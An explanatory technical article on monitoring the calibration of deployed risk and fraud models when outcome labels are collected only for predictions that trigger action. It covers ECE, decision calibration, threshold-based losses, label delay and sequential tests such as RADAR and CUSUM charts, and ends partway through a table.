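# Calibration monitoring of deployed models when only the predictions that trigger action are checked

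## What is calibration monitoring, and why is it often limited to predictions that trigger action?

Calibration monitoring means checking whether the probabilities a deployed model gives still match how often the predicted events happen. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and banks use them to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Usually, a probability above a certain level prompts someone to order a test, freeze a card or open a review. To check the model, the operator has to learn what happened in each case, but many operators learn this only for the cases that triggered action.

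Calibration monitoring is part of the wider monitoring of AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of a system that is in at least partial operation as monitoring. The report's main argument for monitoring is that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

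### Scores, outcomes and calibration

A *score* is the probability a model gives that an event will occur in a case. The case's *label* is its recorded outcome, event or no event, or an expert's verdict where nobody can observe the outcome directly. *Calibration* is agreement between scores and event rates. For example, if weather forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast 60% chance of rain (Hu and Wu, 2024, *Calibration Error for Decision Making*).

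Here is a made-up record of 100 cases.

| Score | Cases | Events expected from the scores | Events that occurred | Event rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 |

The scores add up to 31 expected events, and 32 occurred. Judged by the totals, the model looks almost perfect. It isn't: the scores of 0.40 are too low, the scores of 0.70 are too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. The usual summary measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), prevents the cancelling by ignoring the direction of each gap:

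ECE = Σ (n / N) × |r − s|

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of cases in a group, r is the group's event rate and s is its mean score. N is the total number of cases. For the table this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the scores are off by five percentage points on average. Real scores seldom repeat exactly, so analysts usually sort them into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and treat each bin as a group.

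Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven weaknesses of ECE. A model that gives every case the same score, equal to the overall event rate, has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling cases apart. ECE also tends to shrink as the number of data points grows, even when calibration stays the same, so a figure from 500 labels is not directly comparable with one from 10,000. The most relevant weakness here is that ECE can hide large relative errors when scores are tiny. If a model gives 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01, it is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the gap is only 0.009. Fraud detection and disease screening mostly produce such small scores.

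The *threshold* is the score at or above which the system acts. Setting it means weighing unnecessary actions against missed cases. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and refers people with high scores for a molecular test. The scores rank people but are not standardised probabilities. In one project in the Philippines, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but it also increased the estimated share of tuberculosis cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These estimates are rough because the project never tested most of the people with low scores.

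*Calibration drift* is a change over time in how well scores match event rates. Ordinary changes can cause it. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the examples of a factory that changes its supplier of materials and of surgical patients who start to receive new treatments. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, explain that a model built in a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis may give risks that are too low in a hospital where 20% do. They also cite a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the observed rates, so an operator who monitored only the ranking would have missed the drift.

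### What it takes to check a prediction

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and a single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. A score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. But in Lane's example, ten cases with that score and seven events are perfectly calibrated as a set. Checking a prediction therefore means obtaining its label and adding it to the tally for its group.

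Calibration monitoring requires little record-keeping. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that needs four running sums for each risk group: the number of patients, the events observed, the events expected, and a variance term for how much the event count would vary by chance. Each new patient changes the sums of one group, so the operator doesn't have to reopen earlier records. Sums kept from the first day of deployment show whether the model has been calibrated over the whole period; to follow drift, the operator restarts them every month or quarter. The monitor that Franck and colleagues propose uses scores and outcomes and requires no access to the model's internals.

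Calibration monitoring is therefore limited by the supply of labels. *Monitoring coverage* is the share of predictions for which a monitor obtains a label. Coverage can vary widely across scores, and many labels in one score group don't make up for a shortage in another. If no labels ever arrive for scores below 0.20, there is no direct evidence about calibration in that range.

### Why labels gather where the system acts

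The action itself very often produces the label. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day, each of which starts an investigation that labels the transaction. The same happens in medicine when the action is a biopsy or an operation. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* reports that, for thyroid nodules of uncertain nature, tissue confirmation was generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. It ranks this as the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covers. Statisticians who study diagnostic tests call this pattern partial verification. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that people with a positive first test are more likely to get the definitive test because they are presumably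 more likely to have the disease.

Lending reverses the pattern. A lender refuses applicants with a high risk of default, who then have no loan to default on, so outcomes exist only for the people the lender accepted. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, treat this as a case of the model's own decisions withholding labels, a problem studied separately under the name "selective labels". In fraud review and medical testing, outcomes are instead missing below the threshold. These are the relevant cases for a monitor confined to *acted-on predictions*, meaning predictions whose score reached the threshold and triggered the action.

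Cost is another reason to check only the predictions that trigger action. Hospitals and researchers use algorithms to find patients with a given condition in electronic health records, and the standard way to validate one is to have clinicians read patient charts. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, point out that the flagged patients may be few enough to review in full, while the unflagged patients can outnumber them by orders of magnitude. Investigators therefore often read every flagged chart and only some of the others, sometimes none. Reviewers also find more cases per chart among flagged patients. If 40% of flagged patients and 1% of unflagged patients have the condition, a reviewer will find, on average, one case in every two or three flagged charts but only one in every hundred unflagged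 charts.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers *audits*, which are labels obtained for cases that would otherwise go unchecked. Auditing a payment that the system would have handled automatically takes up analyst capacity immediately, but the evidence arrives only when the label does. A fraud manager with a full queue therefore has a reason to put audits off.

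A needless action also affects someone who may complain, such as a patient with a clean biopsy or a customer whose card is declined. A *miss*, an event in a case the system did not act on, can go unnoticed for a long time. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that the true status of a payment without an alert emerges only if the customer reports it, possibly several days later, and that some customers rarely read their card statements. Unreported fraud can therefore be recorded as a genuine payment.

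Content moderation has a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detects ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. This process supplies human verdicts only on the detected conversations. According to the same post, when the company's filters fail to block content they should have blocked, it is usually because the classifier underestimated the severity, so those errors are among the low scores.

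There are practical reasons for checking only the predictions that trigger action. Labels from these cases are a by-product of work that somebody has to do anyway, the predicted event is common among them, and they show whether the actions were worth taking. But these are reasons of convenience, and they would apply just as well if the scores below the threshold were badly wrong.

### Three meanings of latency

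Discussions of monitoring use "latency" for three quite different stretches of time.

*Serving latency* is the time a check adds before the system can respond or act. If a human must approve every flagged message before the system blocks it, the wait for approval is serving latency. A calibration monitor that tallies labels afterwards adds none, whether it covers 5% of predictions or all of them.

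*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) writes this delay as Δ, so a case that arrives at time t gets its label at time t + Δ. In a working card-fraud system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. In clinical settings the delay can last months or years, according to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which calls the interval between decision and label the "blind period".

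Prati and de Faria use a product of two factors, each either 0 or 1, to distinguish late labels from labels that never arrive. The first factor is 1 once the delay has passed, and the second is 1 if the case will ever receive a label. An operator can use the label only when both are 1, and waiting can change only the first. For an *unchecked prediction*, whose outcome the monitor never obtains, the delay is in effect infinite.

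*Detection delay* is the time between the start of a drift and the monitor's alarm. Statisticians often count it in observations, which can hide how long it is. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which lasts two months if one sample arrives per day but one second if 60 arrive per second. A calibration monitor's observations are labels, so its detection delay depends on how many labels arrive per day, and any label delay adds to it. A short detection delay means little without the false alarm rate, because a more sensitive monitor also goes off more often when nothing has changed. The standard measure of false alarms, defined in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), is the average run length to a false alarm, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm when there is no change.

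### A worked example

A hypothetical system handles 10,000 cases a day. A needless action causes a loss of 1 unit, and a miss causes a loss of 4. For a case with event probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p from acting and 4p from not acting. These are equal at p = 0.20, so that is the threshold for acting.

At the start the model is calibrated in every row of this table.

| Group | Cases a day | Mean score | Events a day | Event rate |
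|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on: score 0.20 or more | 500 | 0.40 | 200 | 40% |
| Not acted on: score from 0.05 up to 0.20 | 500 | 0.08 | 40 | 8% |
| Not acted on: score below 0.05 | 9,000 | about 0.006 | 55 | about 0.6% |
| All cases not acted on | 9,500 | 0.01 | 95 | 1% |

Of the 500 actions, 300 are needless and cost 300 units, and the 95 missed events cost another 380. Errors therefore cost 680 units a day even when the model is working properly. If the operator labels only the cases acted on, monitoring coverage is 5%, although those 500 labels include 200 of the day's 295 events, about two thirds.

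Two drifts can then strike the system. In both, the model itself stays as it was.

In drift A, the event rate among acted-on cases rises from 40% to 50%. The system still acts on 500 cases a day with a mean score of 0.40, but 250 of them are now events, up from 200. The other 9,500 cases do not change.

In drift B, a new kind of case appears, such as a fraud scheme that emerged after the model's training. Each day, 190 of these cases replace 190 ordinary low-score cases. The model gives them scores near 0.01, but half of them are events. Among the 9,500 cases the system does not act on, events rise from 95 to about 190 a day and the event rate rises from 1% to about 2%, while the mean score stays at 0.01. The 500 acted-on cases do not change.

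## Which predictions must be calibrated for decisions to be sound?

The system in the worked example acts at a score of 0.20 because a miss costs four times as much as a needless action. The same reasoning gives a threshold for any pair of costs. Let a be the cost of a needless action and b the cost of a miss. For a case with event probability p, acting has an expected loss of a(1 − p) and doing nothing has an expected loss of bp. Acting is at least as good when a(1 − p) ≤ bp, which rearranges to

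p ≥ a / (a + b) = t

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so 100 and 400 give the same threshold as 1 and 4. If a miss cost nine times as much as a needless action, the threshold would fall to 0.10.

### What a wrong score costs

Suppose the model gives a group of cases the same score, and events occur among them at a true rate q. Doing nothing loses bq per case on average, and acting loses a(1 − q). The difference is

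bq − a(1 − q) = (a + b)q − a = (a + b)(q − t)

If the score and q lie on the same side of t, the system takes the better action anyway and the error costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, the system takes the worse action and loses (a + b) × |q − t| more per case than it had to. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, derive the same avoidable loss with the two costs scaled to add up to 1. In the worked example they add up to 5, which gives these figures:

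| Score | True event rate | Error in the score | What the system does | Better action | Avoidable loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Acts | Act | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 | Acts | Do nothing | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 | Nothing | Act | 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Nothing | Act | 5 × 0.30 = 1.50 |

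An error of 40 percentage points at the top of the table changes no action, but an error of six points just above the threshold does. The direction of the error matters too. Above the threshold, only an overestimate can do harm, by triggering a needless action, while below it only an underestimate can, by hiding a case that needed action. If the model gives 0.40, which is above the threshold, and the true rate is 0.50, acting is even more clearly right than the prediction suggested.

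Small errors are most dangerous close to the threshold. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* gives an extreme example in which events occur in 75% of cases and the threshold is also 0.75. The model scores every case that will be an event slightly below 0.75 and every other case slightly above it. All the scores are very close to 0.75, which would be perfectly calibrated if every case received it, yet the system acts on exactly the wrong cases. In medicine, *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (2011) also reports that the benefit of treating people by predicted risk is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the treatment threshold.

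Checking only a narrow band around the threshold would be a mistake, though. The last row of the table has the score furthest below the threshold and the largest loss per case. A score of 0.02 is a safe reason to do nothing only if someone has established that the true rate isn't far above 0.02.

Average calibration error is a poor guide to whether decisions are sound. Hu and Wu give an example in which half the scores are 0.4, with a true rate of 0.2, and the other half are 0.6, with a true rate of 0.8. The expected calibration error is 0.2, which looks bad, but a decision maker with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing from the miscalibration. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared models' calibration error with how much they gained from moving the threshold, over 45 prediction tasks. If poor calibration leads to poor decisions at a given threshold, models with a large calibration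 error should gain most. There was practically no correlation (−0.09 for the usual version of calibration error), and the neural network, which had by far the largest average calibration error, gained least. The study measured gains with F1, a score that balances precision against the share of events found, so its result doesn't carry over directly to losses in money or health. It does suggest that an operator can't judge from a single overall calibration figure whether the threshold is in the right place.

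### Acted-on and decision-relevant predictions

A prediction is *decision-relevant* if a realistic error in its score could change which action is better. This differs from whether the prediction triggers action. In the worked example, a payment with a score of 0.95 triggers action, but acting would be a mistake only if the true probability were below 0.20. A payment with a score of 0.18 doesn't trigger action, though doing nothing would be the wrong choice if the score were just two or three percentage points too low.

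Operators can tell from the system's log which predictions were acted on, but not which were decision-relevant. A prediction is decision-relevant if a realistic error in it could change the decision. Without labels from a score range, operators can't know how large the errors there could realistically be.

The best argument for concentrating on the cases that matter to the decision comes from online advertising. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft system in which a model scores how relevant an advertisement is to a search, filters remove some candidates, and the rest enter an auction. The scores were well calibrated when they left the model, with an expected calibration error of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, but the same model's error was about 8 points among the candidates that reached the auction. The team then fitted a correction to those candidates,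 which reduced their calibration error by 60% and 71% in a live test in two regions.

The cause was the information that the filters used. Somani and colleagues prove that a calibrated score stays calibrated among selected cases if the selection depends only on the score, or on the score and pure chance. It can fail if the selection draws on anything else that helps predict the outcome. For cases with similar scores, they write

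mean error among selected cases = mean error among all cases + Cov(R, A) / Pr(A = 1)

Here R is the outcome minus the score, A is 1 for a selected case and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when selected cases have more events than their scores suggest. Suppose 100 cases have a score of 0.30 and 30 of them are events. An analyst dismisses 40 that look harmless, of which only 4 are events. Of the remaining 60, 26 are events, or 43%. If only those 60 were checked, the model would appear to underestimate risk, even though its score was right for the full 100 and the higher rate came from information the analyst added.

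If the score alone triggers the action, good calibration over all cases implies good calibration among the acted-on ones. The reverse doesn't follow, because a monitor of acted-on cases has no outcomes from below the threshold. If people or extra rules also influence the action, the acted-on cases may not represent even other cases with the same score.

*Lost in the Funnel* advises calibrating scores where they are used. A threshold uses the score of every case it sorts, including those it rejects, so this advice does not support checking only the predictions that trigger action. The Microsoft team fitted its correction before the auction applied its quality threshold, which it could do because its relevance labels cover advertisements that were never shown. Most fraud teams and hospitals have no comparable labels for the cases they don't act on.

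### One condition for each action

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines *decision calibration* for a decision maker who acts as if the scores were true and uses them to forecast the resulting loss. A model has decision calibration for a family of losses and decision rules if these forecasts match the real average losses. In its simplest form, given in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024), the requirement is that for each action, the outcome minus the score averages to zero, or nearly zero, over the cases that get that action.

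With two actions, there are two conditions. Let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, let S be the score, and let 1{…} be 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

- Condition for acting: E[(Y − S) × 1{S ≥ t}] = 0
- Condition for doing nothing: E[(Y − S) × 1{S < t}] = 0

It is easy to see where these come from. For an acted-on case the operator forecasts a loss of a(1 − S), and the real loss is a(1 − Y). For any other case the forecast is bS and the real loss is bY. Adding up the differences gives

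forecast loss − real loss = a × (sum of Y − S over acted-on cases) − b × (sum of Y − S over all other cases)

For one pair of costs, the two sums could happen to cancel and leave the total right. Decision calibration requires the forecast to hold for a whole family of costs, so each sum must be zero by itself.

A monitor that checks only acted-on predictions tests whether calibration is good enough to justify acting, but not whether it is good enough to justify doing nothing. Collecting more labels above the threshold would not change that.

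The two drifts from the worked example show how badly this can turn out.

| | Mean of outcome − score, acted-on cases | Mean of outcome − score, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| Drift A | +0.10 | 0 |
| Drift B | 0 | about +0.01 |

Drift A violates the condition for acting, so the monitor should eventually raise an alarm. Yet the operator is better off, because 250 of the 500 daily actions are now unnecessary, down from 300. Drift B violates the condition for doing nothing. The monitor cannot detect this drift, and the operator's forecast of the daily loss becomes about 380 units too low.

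One way to work around the missing labels is to get the total number of events from another source. The two averages in the conditions add up to the average over all cases, so an operator who knows that total can find the missing average by subtraction. However, the total must include the misses, which are the hardest events to count.

Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration has two benefits: the forecast loss is right on average, and the decision maker would not have done better by following a rule designed for another loss function in the family. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these benefits "no surprises" and "no regrets" when describing full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that taking the scores at face value is the optimal policy for a decision maker who knows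 only that decision calibration holds and wants the best worst-case result.

Zhao and colleagues value the "no surprises" benefit partly because labels often come late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients, and a trustworthy forecast of the loss would stand in for them. But to know that the forecast is trustworthy, the hospital needs labels from patients it treated and from patients it didn't.

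Their experiments suggest that ordinary models can fail the test by a wide margin. They took a neural network that classifies skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy and imagined a hospital using its probabilities to decide whether to treat. The true loss was generally much greater than the hospital would have forecast. After about five rounds of correction, the two almost matched, and accuracy rose slightly. The method also narrowed the gap on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although the benefit was smaller with 1,000 categories than with 10. These tests used fixed datasets with every label present, so they show that the conditions can be checked, and failures repaired, when labels exist for every action, but not how to get those labels.

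### How much the two conditions guarantee

Both conditions concern group averages, so errors within a group can cancel. Suppose 1,000 cases have a score of 0.18 and a true rate of 0.26, and another 1,000 have a score of 0.10 and a true rate of 0.02. The average error is zero, so the condition for doing nothing holds. Yet leaving the first 1,000 cases alone loses 0.30 units per case, or 300 units in all.

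A weaker pair of conditions comes from medical statistics. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) compares using a model with treating everyone and with treating no one. It compares them by *net benefit*, the share of patients correctly treated minus the share treated needlessly, with the second share weighted by t / (1 − t), where t is the treatment threshold. The model has a higher net benefit than treating no one exactly when the event rate among treated patients is above t, and a higher net benefit than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among untreated patients is below t. Both conditions can hold even if the event rates don't match the model's scores.

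The second comparison again needs outcomes from people the system did not flag. Hoessly shows why this matters with a simple model, using only age and blood pressure, fitted to the SUPPORT dataset of seriously ill hospital patients. For thresholds between roughly 0.10 and 0.23, both the patients the model flagged and those it did not had event rates above the threshold, so treating everyone would have been better. A hospital that reviewed only flagged patients would have missed this, because their event rates were above the threshold, as they should be.

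Passing both of Hoessly's comparisons is a weak requirement. In drift B the event rate among cases left alone rises to 2%, which is far below 20%, so the system still beats acting on everyone. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021), Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite a miscalibrated model that beats both blanket policies but could be much improved by recalibration. They argue that such miscalibration should count as clinically harmful. An earlier version of Hoessly's paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), also notes that a model can be calibrated at every score and still lead to harmful decisions within subgroups.

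Drift B harms a subgroup. Acting on one of the 190 new cases would save 1.5 units on average, but the score can't separate them from thousands of harmless cases that also score near 0.01. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because lowering it enough to catch the new cases would also trigger action on the harmless ones. If the condition for doing nothing failed, the operator would know that something is wrong below the threshold, but someone would then have to examine the missed events to find out what they have in common.

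### Guarantees for thresholds that may change

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that one fixed decision requires calibration only at the threshold, as long as the model puts other cases on the correct side of it. An operator whose costs never change could therefore rely on a model whose other scores are very unreliable. But costs do change, and the threshold moves with them. If the cost of a miss in the worked example rose from 4 to 9, the threshold would drop from 0.20 to 0.10, and the system would start to act on cases between those values. An operator who had checked only acted-on predictions would have no labels for those cases.

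Several research groups have therefore looked for guarantees that hold for every threshold. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) covers forecasts of a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient if the forecast gives a high enough probability that a current patient will leave within three days. The usual check for such forecasts is that, over all patients together, outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% mark 10% of the time, below its 20% mark 20% of the time, and so on. *Threshold calibration* requires this to hold separately among the patients on each side of the cutoff, for every possible cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the usual check isn't enough to forecast the average loss of every such threshold decision correctly, and that threshold calibration is exactly what a decision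 maker needs to do so.

One recalibration procedure finds the cutoff with the worst error, recalibrates the predictions above and below it separately, and repeats. The proof that it works either assumes unlimited data or applies only to the sample used for recalibration. The evidence that it works for new patients comes from experiments, including one on hospital stays.

Hu and Wu define *calibration decision loss* as the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if every score were replaced with the true event rate for that score. In their example with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, a decision maker with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would act on the cases scored 0.4, whose true rate is only 0.2. The calibration decision loss is always between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.2 means a worst-case loss between 0.04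 and 0.4.

Nobody can reliably estimate full swap regret from a finite set of labels when scores rarely repeat. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why with a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every score is different and has a single outcome, 0 or 1. If each score were replaced in hindsight with its outcome, the model would seem to have wasted at least 1/9 of the possible payoff, however large the sample. ECE has a similar problem. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a low ECE for every kind of data only if its scores mostly take a limited number of repeated values.

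Their own proposal, *cutoff calibration error*, avoids this by looking at ranges of scores:

cutoff calibration error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − S) × 1{S in I}]|

The condition for acting concerns the interval from t to 1, and the condition for doing nothing concerns the interval from 0 up to t. If the cutoff calibration error is small, both conditions therefore nearly hold at every threshold. A small error also limits how much loss could be avoided by adjusting the scores without ever ranking a lower-scored case above a higher-scored one, a restriction most operators would accept anyway. When the costs add up to 1, no such adjustment could reduce the average loss by more than twice the cutoff calibration error. In the worked example, where the costs add up to 5, the limit is ten times the error.

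Rossellini and colleagues also show that the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n labels. With 10,000 labels, their formal bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 0.22 of the truth. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of cases, and typical errors are much smaller. The labels have to come from a random sample of all cases, because labels from only the cases that were acted on cover just the intervals from the threshold upwards.

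Gopalan and colleagues show that the loss remains measurable for adjustments that don't preserve the order of the scores, provided each adjustment crosses any given level only a limited number of times. It isn't measurable for the family of all smooth adjustments, because a smooth curve can still cross the threshold between any two neighbouring scores and can therefore fit the noise in any sample.

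In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues found a way to keep the full guarantee. They prove that no measure can both be estimated from data and limit the loss of people who act on exact scores as if they were correct. Instead, they have the decision maker round each score to a grid and act on the rounded value. Their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, uses a grid whose rounding error is about as large as the calibration error. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the measure is at most α, a decision maker who rounds this way could gain at most 4α by switching actions in hindsight.

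| Measure | What a low value guarantees | How the estimation error shrinks with n labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Little avoidable loss for any decision | It doesn't |
| Cutoff calibration error | Little avoidable loss compared with order-preserving adjustments | 1/√n |
| ECE with a suitable number of bins | Little avoidable loss for any decision, if users round scores first | 1/∛n |
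| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Little avoidable loss for any decision, if users round scores first | Almost 1/√n |

In simulations, the new measure gave the most stable estimates in most settings. It also continued to track the avoidable loss when the best adjustment did not preserve the order of the scores, whereas cutoff calibration error no longer tracked it.

The rounding makes some decisions random. On a grid with steps of 1/8, a score of 0.18 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.44 and 0.125 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.20, the system would act on a random 44% of such cases. A variant that always rounds down keeps the guarantees and removes the randomness, but the system would then not act on a case with a score of 0.22, which rounds down to 0.125. Cutoff calibration error is probably the more natural choice for an operator with two actions and one threshold. The new measure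 is more useful to a provider whose scores go to many users with different decisions.

### Alarms that respond only to worse decisions

All these measures start from the scores, but it is also possible to test directly whether a decision is still good enough. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test called RADAR for decisions that an organisation optimised once and then left in place, such as a delivery plan or a map of police zones. RADAR raises an alarm only if the old decision has become worse than the best available one by more than a set tolerance. By contrast, *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a calibration monitor that can raise an alarm even when calibration improves.

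RADAR assumes that the analyst knows the general form of what the organisation wants to minimise, but perhaps not the weights, such as how much a minute of response time counts against an hour of workload. It has three steps:

1. It looks for the weights under which the old decision would have been the best one on the old data.
2. It splits the recent data at random into two halves and uses one half to find the best decision for current conditions.
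3. On the other half, it calculates how much worse the old decision does than the new one. It raises an alarm if this gap, minus the tolerance, is large compared with its standard error (more than 1.64 standard errors for a 5% false alarm rate).

The split matters because a decision always looks good on the data that produced it. For continuous monitoring, RADAR repeats the second and third steps on a moving window of recent data.

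In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used pictures of fashion items to represent demand in a shop that had divided its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories. A harmless shift changed the items within the clothing group but not the group's share of demand. A harmful shift changed the best division of the shelves but barely changed the cost of the existing division. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each test raised an alarm at the largest shift reported.

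| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the distribution of images | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Change in the cost of the existing decision | 6% | 4% |

The last row shows that losses can stay level while a better decision becomes available, so operators who watch only their losses can miss a harmful shift. RADAR also missed almost a third of these shifts, and it caught only 14% when they were a third as large.

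Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the map of patrol zones that Atlanta's police used from December 2011 to March 2019. It first raised an alarm in June 2016. The difference in workload between zones grew in 2017, and the map that replaced the old one reduced workload imbalance by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%. A standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check from the beginning, so the police could not have used it to decide when to redraw the map. RADAR's result is encouraging, but it comes from one alarm in one city, and nobody knows the exact month in which the old map stopped being good enough.

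The method has several acknowledged limits. If the assumed form of the objective is wrong, the measured gap may not match any real loss. Sometimes several sets of weights fit the old decision equally well but give different answers about whether it is still adequate, and more recent data can't settle the matter. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the decision is sound, since there may be too little data to detect a problem. Strict control of false alarms over repeated checks is left to future work.

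For a system that acts on scores, the decision under test would be the threshold, and RADAR would need an estimate of how losses would have differed at other thresholds. If only acted-on cases have labels and the operator considers raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30, every case whose treatment would change has a label, and the comparison is straightforward if the action did not alter the outcome. If the operator considers lowering the threshold to 0.10, none of the affected cases has a label. Monitoring with only these labels can therefore show that the system acts too often, but not that it acts too rarely.

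## How is a loss of calibration detected as outcomes arrive?

Suppose the operator in the worked example compares the event rate among each day's 500 acted-on cases with their mean score, using an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level. Even when nothing has changed, the test raises an alarm on about one day in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, over 30 days and practically 100% over a year.

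### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

Pooling the labels from all days doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can still stop when the data happen to look worst. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated common tests of which of two forecasters is better. The tests should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but the rate rose to as much as 15% when the analyst could stop early.

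The operator could instead run a single test at the end of the year. That keeps false alarms at 5%, but a drift in January goes unnoticed until December, and the test may miss it even then. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of weather forecasts that are biased in one direction for the first half of the year and in the other direction for the second half, which can look calibrated over the full year.

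Rule-of-thumb cutoffs can also raise false alarms when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 days on data that had not changed. One of them was the population stability index, which banks often use to compare current data with a reference set. With its standard cutoff of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, but on an average of 1.6 days when the batch had 200. These detectors look at a model's inputs rather than its calibration, but a fixed cutoff on a calibration gap has the same weakness because small batches can produce large gaps by chance.

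If a test is repeated at regular intervals and each look has the same chance α of a false alarm, given that none has happened yet, the average run length, or average time to a false alarm, is 1/α looks. A daily test at the 5% level gives its first false alarm after 20 days on average, and an operator who wants an average of 200 days needs a daily rate of 0.5%. The time to the first false alarm varies widely around the average. With an average of 200 looks, half of all first false alarms come within 138 looks, and a tenth within 21.

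*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) also lists two stricter guarantees, which limit the probability of a false alarm either up to a set date or over the life of the monitor. But methods that control the false alarm rate rather than the average run length often take longer to detect a real change, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

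### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s, and surgeons later adapted them to account for differences in risk between patients. Franck and colleagues extended the surgical version to detect more kinds of miscalibration.

Their chart needs a specific picture of what a loss of calibration would look like. They describe it through odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

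true odds = δ × (odds implied by the score)^γ

If δ and γ are both 1, the scores are right. Changing δ moves all the event rates up or down, and changing γ pushes them away from 50% or pulls them towards it. The operator chooses the smallest change worth detecting quickly and usually runs several charts side by side, each designed to detect a change in one direction. The table gives the true event rates that four typical settings imply.

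| Chart | Setting | True rate at score 0.10 | At score 0.40 | At score 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up | δ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Shift down | δ = 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
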